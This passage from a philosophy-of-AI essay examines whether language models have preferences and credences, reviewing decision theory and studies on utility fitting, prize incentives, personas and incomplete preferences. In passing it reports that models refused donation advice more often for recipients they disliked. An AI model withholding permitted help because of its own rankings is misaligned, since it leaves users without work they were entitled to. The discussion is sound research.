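If a preference is a disposition to choose, as Savage and many economists think, a model prefers a parrot to a dog if it would pick the parrot when offered both. We can test this by offering the choice in many separate conversations and swapping the order of the options, to check that the model doesn't just tend to answer "A". Because sampling is random, the disposition comes in degrees, and a model might pick the parrot in 90 conversations out of 100.

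If a preference is instead an attitude that explains choices, as most philosophers think, it should affect more than the answers to one kind of question. If the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, he will pick Cardiff from a list, save harder for a trip there and mind more if it is cancelled. Evidence that a model has such an attitude could come from its behaviour outside the choice task, or from an internal state that produces its choices. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), most theories of desire don't require consciousness. On a hedonic theory, however, a system that can't be conscious apparently can't have desires, whatever it chooses.

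Interpretationists hold that a system has preferences if attributing them is a good way to predict its behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that on this view very simple creatures can have attitudes without being conscious or intelligent. *AI Wellbeing* notes that some versions of the view might attribute beliefs and desires to a thermometer, which may make them too permissive.

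Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, use a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Attributing mental states to a system must predict its behaviour accurately and robustly, and more efficiently than describing its physical workings or design. Wilson, the volleyball that the stranded Chuck treats as a friend in the film *Cast Away*, fails this test. If a second castaway guessed independently at Wilson's wishes, the two men would have no reason to agree, because the ball never does anything that could correct them. A chatbot responds, so if both men expect it to refuse a request and it complies, both have to change their minds. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025) also takes an interpretationist approach.

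By this standard, if utilities fit a model's choices well, that is some evidence that the model has preferences. With 72 options there are 2,556 possible pairs, so if 72 utilities predict nearly all the model's choices, they describe its behaviour much more briefly than a list of its answers. But the standard also requires robustness, and the utilities may predict only answers to that kind of question.

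In their earlier paper, Keeling and Street draw a similar distinction about credences. Behaviourists regard credences as formal constructs derived from choices, while mentalists regard them as real psychological states that help to cause behaviour. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models mean the mentalist kind, because these researchers cite what models report and how often they give each answer, rather than consistent choices. The researchers also say that a model's credences give insight into its processing, which a construct with no causal role could not do. If a model's dispositions to choose satisfy a theorem's axioms, they are enough for behaviourist credences. To infer mentalist credences from preferences, we would also need reason to think that the preferences reflect attitudes.

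### Bets without stakes

Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons why the methods of decision theory are unlikely to reveal a language model's beliefs. First, it is unclear whether models have preferences. Second, nobody can pay them. Third, their behaviour is limited, because they only output probabilities for tokens, don't plan far ahead and have no robust way of changing the world.

The usual methods of measuring degrees of belief rely on the subject wanting a payment. A choice between bets on rain and on snow shows which someone thinks more likely only if they want the prize. The quadratic scoring rule also depends on this. In Herrmann and Levinstein's version, a person who reports a probability $x$ receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the proposition is true and $1-x^2$ if it is false. With a credence of 0.7, they can expect 79 cents if they report 0.7, 75 cents if they report 0.5, and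 70 cents if they report 1. An honest report has the highest expected payment, but a model can't receive the money and might not care about it. If money is worth nothing to the model, the rule gives it no reason to prefer one report to another. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for beliefs in the network's internal states.

Their point about limited behaviour is the most out of date. Developers now run models as agents that use software tools and can work on a task for hours. For example, Slama, Souly and colleagues gave five models a command line, Python and web search, and set them multi-step questions and computer-security challenges (*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, 2026). Agents like these can plan and change things outside the conversation.

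However, more behaviour doesn't necessarily reveal more preferences. An agent that works for hours to make a program pass its tests may want the tests to pass, or it may be disposed to carry out whatever task it is given and would have worked just as hard to make them fail. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world internally, but they think beliefs and desires also require robust dispositions to act. For them, the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They consider models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

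A scoring rule can use any prize the agent wants, not only money. An experimenter could, for example, donate to a cause that the model ranks highly. Rewarding a model during training is different, because the reward changes the model instead of giving it something it already wanted. The remaining question is whether the promise of an outcome can influence what a trained model does.

### Prizes that made no difference

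Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes. Some outcomes were policies, and others were numbers of lives saved among members of a religion, an animal species or a nationality. They then used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to fit the choices with a random utility model, which assumes that choices follow fixed utilities plus random noise.

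The utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and an accuracy of at least 0.889 for every model and type of outcome. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same experiments, describes most of the rankings as intuitively sensible. The models preferred saving more lives to fewer, and elephants to cockroaches. But they valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more highly than people from Western Europe. If preferences are dispositions to choose, these models had them, at least among the outcomes tested.

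Zhou and Ackerman then offered the outcomes as prizes. The models wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. In one competition, the sponsor would save 60 giant pandas in return for the best essay on replacing street parking with bike lanes. For each comparison, a model wrote two entries from prompts that differed only in the prize. One prize came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three language models then judged which entry was better without seeing the prizes.

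The researchers also tested whether other changes to the prompt affected writing quality. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the first condition in each row, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked prize against low-ranked prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to try harder against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
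| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize against no stated prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The first row covers 8,400 comparisons, including ties. The better prize didn't reliably improve any model's work on any of the four tasks. Telling the models to try harder reliably improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Models tended to write worse entries for the harmful prizes, which included research on biological weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, even after the researchers removed refusals.

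These comparisons rule out several explanations of the null result. Essays written under an instruction to try harder easily beat those from an ordinary prompt, so the models could write better and the judges could tell when they did. Entries for highly ranked prizes were no better than those from the ordinary prompt, so the models weren't already doing their best. Larger differences in utility didn't improve the writing either, and the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better essays than a competition with no stated prize. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference.

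A reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?* suggested that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. The reply was that harmful prizes affected the writing in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning rarely expressed suspicion. This is reasonable, but the harmful prizes may have triggered a trained aversion to certain topics, which could affect the writing even if the model didn't believe anyone would fund the prizes.

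The null result also has limits. Telling models to try harder didn't improve their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, so the researchers chose tasks on which it did have an effect. They didn't test the most advanced models. The confidence interval doesn't rule out a small effect. The one exception to the general pattern was that the entry for the preferred policy won more often when the two policies were furthest apart in a model's ranking. The post attributes this to models doing worse work for policies they ranked low, similar to the effect of the harmful prizes.

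### Advice, refusals and test scores

Slama and colleagues found clearer links between preferences and behaviour. They asked five models from two unnamed companies to say which they preferred in every pair drawn from 72 possible donation recipients, and repeated each pair five times. They also asked each model to rank 36 of the recipients directly. The two methods gave very similar rankings, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

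In new conversations, a user asked for advice on which of two recipients to support. The ranking implied by a model's advice correlated with its preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among the 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The user never told the models to follow their own preferences, but did acknowledge that the decision was subjective when asking about pairs.

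The advice is not entirely independent evidence, since asking which recipient a user should support is much like asking which one the model prefers. Refusals are more informative. Models often declined to give advice, so the researchers counted how many attempts it took to get a valid answer. All five models refused more often when they ranked the recipients low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models also gave different reasons for refusing, calling the choice a personal decision in 96 to 99 per cent of refusals about their most preferred recipients and 51 to 61 per cent of those about their least preferred.

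The models' preferences had much less effect on how well they did on tasks. Slama and colleagues gave them yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that a correct answer would let the user donate prize money to a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient. One of them was less than one percentage point more accurate for its most preferred recipients than for its least preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Another model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship.

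In the experiments with software tools, the researchers compared each model's five most preferred recipients with its five least preferred and found no significant effect on performance. They caution that these experiments were too small to detect a small effect.

### What effort can show

An agent can prefer an outcome without working harder for it. Suppose extra effort would raise an agent's chance of winning a prize by 0.1 but would itself reduce the agent's utility by 5 units. The effort is worthwhile for a prize worth 100 units, since the expected gain is 0.1 × 100 = 10, but not for a prize worth 20, since the expected gain is 0.1 × 20 = 2. If the agent thought that effort made no difference to its chance of winning, the effort wouldn't be worthwhile for either prize. A model's failure to work harder therefore doesn't by itself show that it is indifferent to the prize, because effort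 depends on credences as well as utilities.

Training may also prevent a preference from affecting the work. A surgeon may like one patient more than another and still operate equally well on both. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful could similarly outweigh their preferences when they do a task for a user. If so, preferences might have more effect in ambiguous situations, or in models with less of this training. They also suggest that the rankings reflect associations learned from text, which can produce consistent answers without strongly influencing anything else. They think this second explanation probably accounts for their results, partly because they kept the models' reasoning to a minimum.

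Zhou and Ackerman conclude that models' choices between pairs don't reveal desires that motivate them the way comparable preferences would motivate people or animals. Their experiments support this for the outcomes and tasks they tested, but don't show that models have no desires. The companion post acknowledges this but recommends assuming that models have none until there is evidence that they do. The refusals in Slama and colleagues' study are some evidence of a wider influence, but the models refused while giving advice about the same recipients.

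The null result matters less if a preference is only a disposition to choose. Savage's theorem requires an agent to choose between acts, but not to try harder for better outcomes. If a model chooses consistently between hypothetical bets, a behaviourist can apply the theorem even if the prizes wouldn't motivate the model to do anything else. Eliciting a model's probabilities by rewarding accuracy is more doubtful, because the scoring rule works only if the prize influences what the model reports, and the prizes in these experiments didn't influence the quality of its writing.

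A behaviourist has to account for the findings of *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares models' choices in strategic games with their answers to the standard one-off questions that economists and psychologists use to measure how people value their own and others' payoffs. The preferences estimated from the questions put more weight on the partner's payoff and on the environment than those estimated from the games. If a model weighs the same outcomes differently in different settings, no single utility function describes its choices in all of them. A representation theorem might still apply within one setting, but the model's preferences there might not carry over to others.

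### Whose preferences they would be

A representation theorem also requires all the preferences in the ordering to belong to one agent. Slama and colleagues asked each model 12,780 questions, covering 2,556 pairs five times, with each question in a separate conversation. To treat the answers as a single ordering, we have to attribute them to something those conversations have in common.

The preferences might belong to the model itself, the trained network. But the same network can play many characters with different preferences. Developers train it to play a helpful assistant by default, and a user can ask it to play someone else. Keeling and Street attribute beliefs and desires to the characters and doubt that the network has a mind of its own. They cite evidence that, outside conversations between a user and an assistant, chat models behave much like models trained only to predict text.

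Keeling and Street compare a chatbot's character with the characters in a game of Dungeons & Dragons, where one person plays a queen and another plays a bard. We can predict the game by attributing desires to the queen and the bard, but we do at least as well by attributing them only to the players, who want to keep the game going and know how their characters should act. We therefore don't need to suppose that the queen and the bard have minds. Keeling and Street think that a chatbot's character has no such player, so the character's own mental states best explain its behavior.

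The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks a lasting character is an illusion. Computers in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might each produce part of the same conversation, and only the text connects those parts. Keeling and Street reply that the character exists in the conversation, not inside any one computer, and can continue as long as whatever produces the next reply is disposed to carry on in the same way. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly attributes "quasi-desires" to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, not to models or the hardware that runs them.

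If preferences belong to characters in conversations, each character in a typical experiment has expressed only one preference. It could still have a preference ordering, since people also have preferences between options that nobody has offered them. We can even ask fresh copies of the model what the character would have chosen at the same point in the conversation. But their answers may not apply later. Keeling and Street describe how a character can change gradually during a conversation, or suddenly if a user's prompt gets past the model's training. The ordering therefore belongs to a character at a particular point in a conversation.

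The mechanism behind a language model's choices seems to belong largely to the model, while the ranking of options depends on the persona it adopts. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes training simple classifiers, called probes, to predict choices between tasks from the internal activity of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. It reports a pattern of activity that tracks the model's preferences as they change from one prompt to another. According to a summary from MATS, a research programme in AI safety, a probe trained on the helpful assistant can also be used to predict and steer the choices of other personas, including an evil one whose preferences tend to be the opposite of the assistant's.

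An internal state that can change a model's choices is better evidence of an attitude than consistent answers alone. But *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that methods for looking inside models are too fragile to establish beliefs or desires unless researchers ground them in behaviour. The evidence would be stronger if altering the internal state also changed which prizes the model worked harder for.

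Combining different personas' answers can make preferences look incoherent even when each persona's are coherent. Suppose a model's assistant persona prefers A to B and B to C, while its evil persona prefers C to A. An experimenter who combined these three answers would find a cycle that violates transitivity. To apply a representation theorem, the experimenter has to keep the persona fixed, and any credences that result would be that persona's. Another persona of the same model might have different ones.

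## Whether language models rank enough options

Even after an experimenter has fixed the persona, its preferences must cover enough options to determine its degrees of belief. An assistant persona might rank parrots, elections and charities consistently but have no preference between most bets on the weather. Savage's theorem would then not determine its degree of belief in rain.

### What richness requires

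For the classical theorems, an agent's preferences are rich enough if they meet three conditions.

- They are complete over a very large domain, which is every act for Savage and every proposition except the impossible one for Bolker.
- The domain is finely divisible, so the agent can split events or propositions as finely as the proof needs.
- They extend to options that nobody could offer, such as Savage's constant acts or, in Bolker's theory, news about things that no one can influence.

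An agent can fall short of this and still be reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many philosophers think rationality constrains only the judgements someone actually makes, so having no view about this comparison is not a mistake. But the classical theorems don't apply to anyone with such a gap. The finite theorem that follows Ramsey's method relaxes the second condition but not the first.

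### More pairs than anyone could ask about

Savage's domain quickly becomes too large to survey in full. With ten states and ten outcomes there are ten billion acts, and about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> pairs of acts. Asking a language model about a million pairs a second would take more than a million years. A complete ranking of these acts therefore has to consist of dispositions to answer, most of which nobody will ever test, rather than a list of actual answers.

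Language models seem well suited to having such dispositions. A model can respond to a question about any two options describable in a sentence, including impossible ones, and it doesn't get tired. Andrews suggests that the explosion in the number of comparisons, which limits tests on people, may be an advantage with language models because problems and answers are easy to generate. The dispositions are also exact. For any prompt, the network's weights determine a score for "A" and a score for "B" whether or not anyone runs the model, much as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) treat these scores as utilities. They had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and risks. Where they could inspect the network, they used the difference between two scores as the strength of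 a preference.

But having a score for every prompt is a very weak condition. Buchanan and Foster measure completeness as the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on the menu, so a model that picked "A" or "B" at random would count as fully complete, although it ranked nothing. The scores are also assigned to prompts rather than to the options the prompts describe, and moving an investment to a different place on the menu sometimes changed its score.

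A model's answer may also depend on assumptions it adds. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by giving models preferences that settled some comparisons and left others open. When two models compared bundles, they almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", to the open questions, though they answered every matching settled question correctly. In another task, models reached definite answers to unanswerable questions by making extra assumptions. These preferences came from the prompt and weren't the models' own. Still, a model may give a definite answer even if it had no ranking of the options before the question.

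If a preference is only a disposition to choose, it hardly matters that a model constructs its answer when asked, because a model that would construct the same answer every time already has the preference. If a preference is an attitude, a persona with a few stable values could still rank options it had never considered, as someone who knows arithmetic can add numbers they have never added before. But a persona that improvised a new reason for each question would not have a ranking, even though it could answer every question.

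### When models may decline to choose

One way to look for gaps in a model's ranking is to let it answer without choosing either option. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models about 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and creativity, which earlier researchers had drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. They paired every value with every other, in both orders, and asked in five wordings which should take priority when the two conflict. A model could pick either value, answer that they matter equally, or answer that it depends or that it can't decide.

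The researchers call the last two answers neutral. Models declined to rank the values by giving one of these answers between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Some models were also often neutral when the researchers replaced the abstract questions with moral dilemmas, such as having to choose between two actions while monitoring a clinical trial. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly picked an action, while some small Mistral models were neutral about nearly all the dilemmas.

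A forced choice would have turned all these responses into preferences. But "it depends" is a sensible answer to a general question about privacy and truthfulness, and a model could give it and still have a definite preference in every particular case. Savage's theorem needs preferences between particular acts, so the dilemmas are better evidence for his purposes. Jeffrey's agent also ranks vaguely described propositions, so a complete ordering in his theory would cover the general question as well.

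Some models may also have a preference but decline to state it because their developers trained them not to take sides. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) note in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that models often refuse to choose, especially in difficult ethical cases, and may say that they are picking at random.

Another result from Mahajan and colleagues suggests that the neutral answers do carry information. They ranked the 16 values twice for each model, once from its answers to the abstract questions and once from its forced choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When they also forced a choice on the abstract questions, the two rankings for the largest Llama 3.1 model had a correlation of about 0.2. When they let the model answer these questions neutrally and used only its decisive answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7, as we would expect if many of its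 forced answers to these questions had been closer to guesses. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained to produce a reliable ranking.

### Indifference or no preference

Completeness permits ties, so a model violates it only if it neither prefers one of two values nor is indifferent between them. Mahajan and colleagues' neutrality rate combines indifference with this lack of any ranking, although some models clearly favoured one kind of neutral answer. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered that it depends, while Gemma-3-4B called the options equal in about 70 per cent of cases.

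Philosophers distinguish indifference from a gap in someone's preferences by improving one option slightly. Suppose Ann can't choose between a career in dance and one in medicine. If she is indifferent, a small rise in the dancer's salary should make her prefer dancing. If she prefers the better-paid dancing job to the original one but still has no preference between it and medicine, she wasn't indifferent before.

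This small-improvement test assumes that someone who is indifferent between two options and prefers a third to one of them will also prefer the third to the other. *Small amendment arguments* derives the exact conditions of this kind under which such tests reveal incompleteness. An agent that violated these conditions could fail the test without having any gaps in its preferences. Nicolas Espinoza objects in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the test also can't distinguish a gap from vagueness. Ann may have no clear preference because it is indeterminate which career is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether someone is bald. The distinction matters little for deriving credences, because vague preferences don't give the theorems a complete ordering either.

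A single forced choice can't reveal a gap in a model's preferences, because a model that doesn't rank two options still names one, just as an indifferent model does. Repeated forced choices can reveal a little more. Suppose a model picks a donation of 100 dollars to a museum over the same donation to a hospital in half of its conversations, and picks 110 dollars for the museum over 100 dollars for the museum in 99 per cent of them. In a random utility model where the odds depend only on the difference in utility, the model should also pick 110 dollars for the museum over 100 dollars for the hospital in 99 per cent of conversations. If it still picks each option half the time, no single set of utilities with that kind of noise fits its choices.

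A gap in the model's preferences would explain this pattern, but so would noise that is greater when options are harder to compare. Two donations to the same museum are easy to compare because they differ only in size, while donations to a museum and a hospital differ in many ways. The experimenter would therefore do better to offer "equal" and "can't decide" as separate answers, and then improve one option to see whether a model that said "equal" now chooses the improved one.

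Chawla and colleagues allow for random choice by assuming that a model in effect tosses a fair coin with some probability and otherwise follows its utilities. If that probability is 0.4, even an option that the utilities overwhelmingly favour is chosen only 0.2 + 0.6 = 80 per cent of the time. The method estimates how often a model chooses arbitrarily, but not which pairs it fails to rank, because within each ordering they fit, the probability of a coin toss is the same for every pair.

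### Credences from an incomplete ordering

Incomplete preferences can still contain a lot of information about credences. In 1962 Aumann showed that an agent with gaps in its preferences among lotteries can have a utility function. If the agent prefers one lottery to another, the function assigns the preferred one a higher number, but a higher number doesn't imply a preference. Later theorists recovered the preferences exactly by using a set of utility functions instead of one.

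In the 1980s the economist Truman Bewley applied this idea to beliefs. Suppose Ann's credences in rain range from 0.3 to 0.6, and she prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility for every credence in that range. A ticket that pays 10 dollars if it rains is worth between 3 and 6 dollars to her. She prefers the ticket to 2 dollars and prefers 7 dollars to the ticket, but has no preference between the ticket and 4 dollars. She still has none if the cash rises to 4.10, so this is a gap in her preferences rather than a tie. An experimenter who let her answer "can't decide" could find both ends of the range by raising the cash step by step.

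In *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (1995), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane let values as well as beliefs be indefinite. Each of their options assigns a lottery with known chances to every state. They replace completeness and transitivity with the requirement that strict preference be transitive and that no option be preferred to itself, and they keep an axiom much like the sure-thing principle. An agent who satisfies these axioms and a continuity condition has a set of utility functions over options, and prefers one option to another exactly when every function in the set ranks the first higher. Two further axioms let them split each function into a credence function and a utility function that hardly varies with the state.

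Such an ordering may fix little, as the traveller's case shows. He could prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, but have no preference between Bangkok and any lottery over the other two cities. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok's utility could equally well be any number in between.

The credences that fit a set of preferences can also have gaps between them. Seidenfeld and colleagues consider two people who differ in both their credences and their utilities but agree that one prize is better than another. Only two pairs of credences and utilities fit the strict preferences they share, namely each person's own. If one person has a credence of 0.2 in rain and the other 0.6, a credence of 0.4 doesn't fit those preferences, whatever the utilities. A language model with such preferences would have two possible credences in rain, each paired with different utilities,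 and averaging the credences would misdescribe the model.

Preferences with gaps may therefore still be coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that preferences be coherently extendable, meaning that the gaps can be filled without violating transitivity or any other requirement of rationality. Each pair of credences and utilities in the set corresponds to one way of filling them. A language model can meet this standard without ranking ten billion acts, as long as the preferences it does have don't rule out a complete and coherent ordering. But a model with no preferences at all also meets it, and every credence function fits such a model. How much a model's preferences show about its credences depends on how many credence functions they exclude.

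Forced choices can make an agent of this kind look incoherent. Suppose Ann has to choose between the rain ticket and 4.50 dollars, has no preference between them, and decides by Gilboa and Schmeidler's cautious rule. The rule values the rain ticket at 3 dollars, so she takes the cash. It values a ticket that pays 10 dollars if it stays dry at 4 dollars, so she takes 4.50 over that ticket too. An observer who assumed that her preferences were complete would infer that her credences in rain and in dry weather are both below 0.45, and conclude that they don't add up to 1. But her preferences are coherent, and her caution explains both choices.

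*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that forcing fully rational people to rank options they can't compare may make them appear less rational than they are. It adds that the human ratings used to train language models usually involve such forced choices, because raters have to pick one answer and can't call two answers incomparable. A model trained on these ratings learns to rank answers from data that don't show which ones the raters couldn't compare.

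### Tests on a finite set of choices

Economists have another way to avoid Savage's enormous domain. They check whether any credences and utilities could have produced the choices an agent has actually made. Echenique and Saito (2015) do this in *Savage in the Market* for purchases of assets that pay out in different states.

Suppose an experimenter gives a language model points to spend on two kinds of ticket. A rain ticket pays one point if it rains, and a dry ticket pays one point if it doesn't. The model buys as follows when the prices change:

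| Purchase | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Echenique and Saito assume that the agent is risk-averse, so an extra point is never worth more to someone who already has more points. An agent who maximises expected utility spends until the last point spent on each ticket adds the same amount. Write $u'(x)$ for the utility of a little more when the payout is already $x$. For the first purchase,

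$$\frac{P(\text{rain})\,u'(10)}{2} = \frac{P(\text{dry})\,u'(8)}{1}$$

Since $u'(10)$ is no larger than $u'(8)$, the model's credence in rain must be at least twice its credence in dry weather, and therefore at least 2/3. In the second purchase the model bought more dry tickets even though they cost twice as much, so by the same reasoning its credence in rain must be at most 1/3. No credence satisfies both conditions, so the model cannot have maximised expected utility in both of the first two purchases with a single credence function and a single risk-averse utility function.

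Echenique and Saito's axiom extends this reasoning to any number of states and purchases. Take any list of pairs of quantities bought, in which the first quantity in each pair is larger than the second. Suppose each state appears as often among the first quantities as among the second, and so does each purchase. Then, if $p_i$ and $p'_i$ are the prices of the larger and smaller quantities in pair $i$,

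$$\prod_i \frac{p_i}{p'_i} \leq 1$$

Because the appearances match, the unknown credences cancel, and the test uses only prices and quantities. For the first two purchases, we can pair 10 rain tickets with 8 dry ones and 4 dry tickets with 3 rain ones. The product is (2/1) × (2/1) = 4, which violates the axiom. Echenique and Saito prove that a finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if some positive credences and some risk-averse utility function would have produced those purchases. A computer can check the condition efficiently.

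However, passing the test doesn't fix a credence. The first and third purchases pass. The first requires a credence in rain of at least 2/3, and the third, in which the model bought fewer rain tickets at four times the price, requires at most 4/5. Every credence from 2/3 to 4/5 fits both purchases, given a suitable utility function. Further purchases could narrow this range, but they would usually still give only bounds on the credence.

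Those limits also assume that a point is worth the same in every state. Echenique and Saito give a weaker axiom for state-dependent utility, which the first two purchases satisfy. We could therefore explain those purchases by letting the value of points vary with the weather, but then, as with Ann's taxi, they would not fix the credence in rain.

Some choices fail even the weaker test. In Echenique and Saito's example, put in terms of tickets, the agent buys two of each when rain tickets cost 1 and dry tickets cost 2, but eight rain tickets and no dry ones when both cost 1. In the first case, it could have exchanged dry tickets for twice as many rain tickets and didn't, so a dry ticket was worth at least two rain tickets. In the second, it could have exchanged rain tickets for dry ones one for one and didn't, so a dry ticket was worth at most one rain ticket. But a risk-averse agent with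 more rain tickets and fewer dry ones than in the first case should value dry tickets at least as highly relative to rain tickets, however the weather affects the value of points.

Andrews proposes applying the stricter test to language models. An experimenter would assign the model a fixed role, generate many budget problems and describe each in several ways. A violation caused by a change of wording would count against the model. Because purchases can fail the test narrowly or badly, Andrews also defines a score, based on how large a difference between quantities we must ignore before the violations disappear. For the first two purchases in the table, the violation disappears once we stop counting 10 as larger than 8, so the score is 8/10 and the penalty is 0.2.

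Developers could use the penalty to evaluate a model or to train it. Training on it would make the model's choices more coherent, but the training would also partly determine the credences we then derived from those choices. As of August 2026, Andrews had found no test of this kind on a language model's choices. Buchanan and Foster's results give some support to the assumption of risk aversion, since all twelve of their models were risk-averse when choosing investments.

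People don't do well on such tests. Echenique, Imai and Saito, in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, found that most of their subjects' choices fitted some utility function over portfolios, but not subjective expected utility. When prices changed, the subjects adjusted their purchases in the direction the theory predicts, but not by enough. A language model's failure therefore probably rules out only one exact description of its beliefs and values. If failure meant that the model had no credences, most of these people would have none either.

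The budget test also has the weakness of other forced choices, because the model has to buy something. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes work by Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø on agents with incomplete preferences who choose portfolios. The less complete an agent's beliefs or tastes, the more portfolios there are to which it prefers no alternative. A model with such preferences could buy one of these portfolios in one conversation and another in the next, and so fail Echenique and Saito's test without acting against a preference. *Ever since Ellsberg* found signs of both incompleteness and intransitivity in people's choices, a combination that the usual theories don't allow because they drop only one of the two conditions, completeness or transitivity.

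## Whether language models' choices are coherent

A language model's choices can reveal its credences only if those choices are coherent. Mazeika and colleagues claimed in February 2025 that large language models have coherent preferences, which become more coherent as the models get larger. Most of the recent experiments on this question test or challenge that claim.

### Utilities fitted to 500 outcomes

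Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 models with public weights and five proprietary ones. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer and required it to pick one. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. The researchers usually sent each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, and they presented each pair in both orders. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to select which pairs to ask about, giving priority to outcomes that seemed close in utility and had been compared less often.

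A model's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers recorded how often it chose each outcome and fitted a random utility model to these frequencies. In their version, each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and random noise with a variance $\sigma^2$, which can differ from one outcome to another. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, they divide the gap between the two averages by the combined noise:

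$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The model should then choose $x$ with the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If a parrot has an average utility of 1 and a dog has 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time.

In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, which violates transitivity. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. Larger models also chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, although a model with many ties between outcomes can also satisfy completeness.

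If just under 1 per cent of the 20.7 million possible triples were cyclic, there would be about 200,000 cycles. Such preferences violate Savage's P1, which allows no exceptions, but they are much closer to a single ranking than to random choice.

The rankings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also stayed highly correlated when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, changed the punctuation, relabelled the options or put a long software-engineering log before the question. In another test, models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

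### Lotteries with stated and unstated probabilities

None of this involves probability, so Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries to the list of outcomes. Some had stated probabilities, such as a 50 per cent chance of 100 dollars and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. If 100 dollars has a fitted utility of 2 and nothing has 0, this lottery's expected utility is 1, and its fitted utility should be the same. The average gap between lotteries' fitted and expected utilities shrank as models got larger.

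This is a demanding test because the distances between outcomes are inferred from noise in the model's choices, whereas the distances between the traveller's holidays were measured with gambles. The more consistently a model chooses one outcome over another, the further apart the method places them. Distances measured this way might not predict how a model values gambles, so the shrinking gap is some evidence that they measure more than consistency. They are least reliable for outcomes that are far apart, since a model that always chooses the same option gives almost no information about how far apart the outcomes are.

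In the other lotteries, the model had to estimate the probabilities itself. One outcome was that a Democrat wins the US presidency in 2028. The model's utility for this outcome was roughly equal to the probability-weighted average of its utilities for victories by particular Democrats, and here too the gap tended to be smaller in more capable models. This equality is Jeffrey's desirability formula applied to a disjunction, so one could in principle use it to infer the model's credences.

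Whether it does depends on whose probabilities went into the average, and Mazeika and colleagues don't say. Suppose only two Democrats could win, with utilities of 2 and 0, and the model assigns a utility of 1.5 to a Democratic victory. If the researchers supplied their own estimate of 50 per cent for each candidate, the expected utility is 1 and the model appears to be off by 0.5. But a model with a credence of 0.75 in the first candidate would be coherent. With outside probabilities, the test therefore measures both whether the model averages correctly and whether its credences match the researchers'.

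If the researchers instead chose the probabilities that fitted best, any value between 0 and 2 would pass. If they asked the model for its probabilities, a small gap would show that its reports agree with its preferences, which would bear directly on its credences. Even then, the candidates' utilities would have to differ substantially, because if the model valued all the Democrats almost equally, any probabilities would give nearly the same average. We can't treat this result as a measurement of what the models believed without knowing where the probabilities came from.

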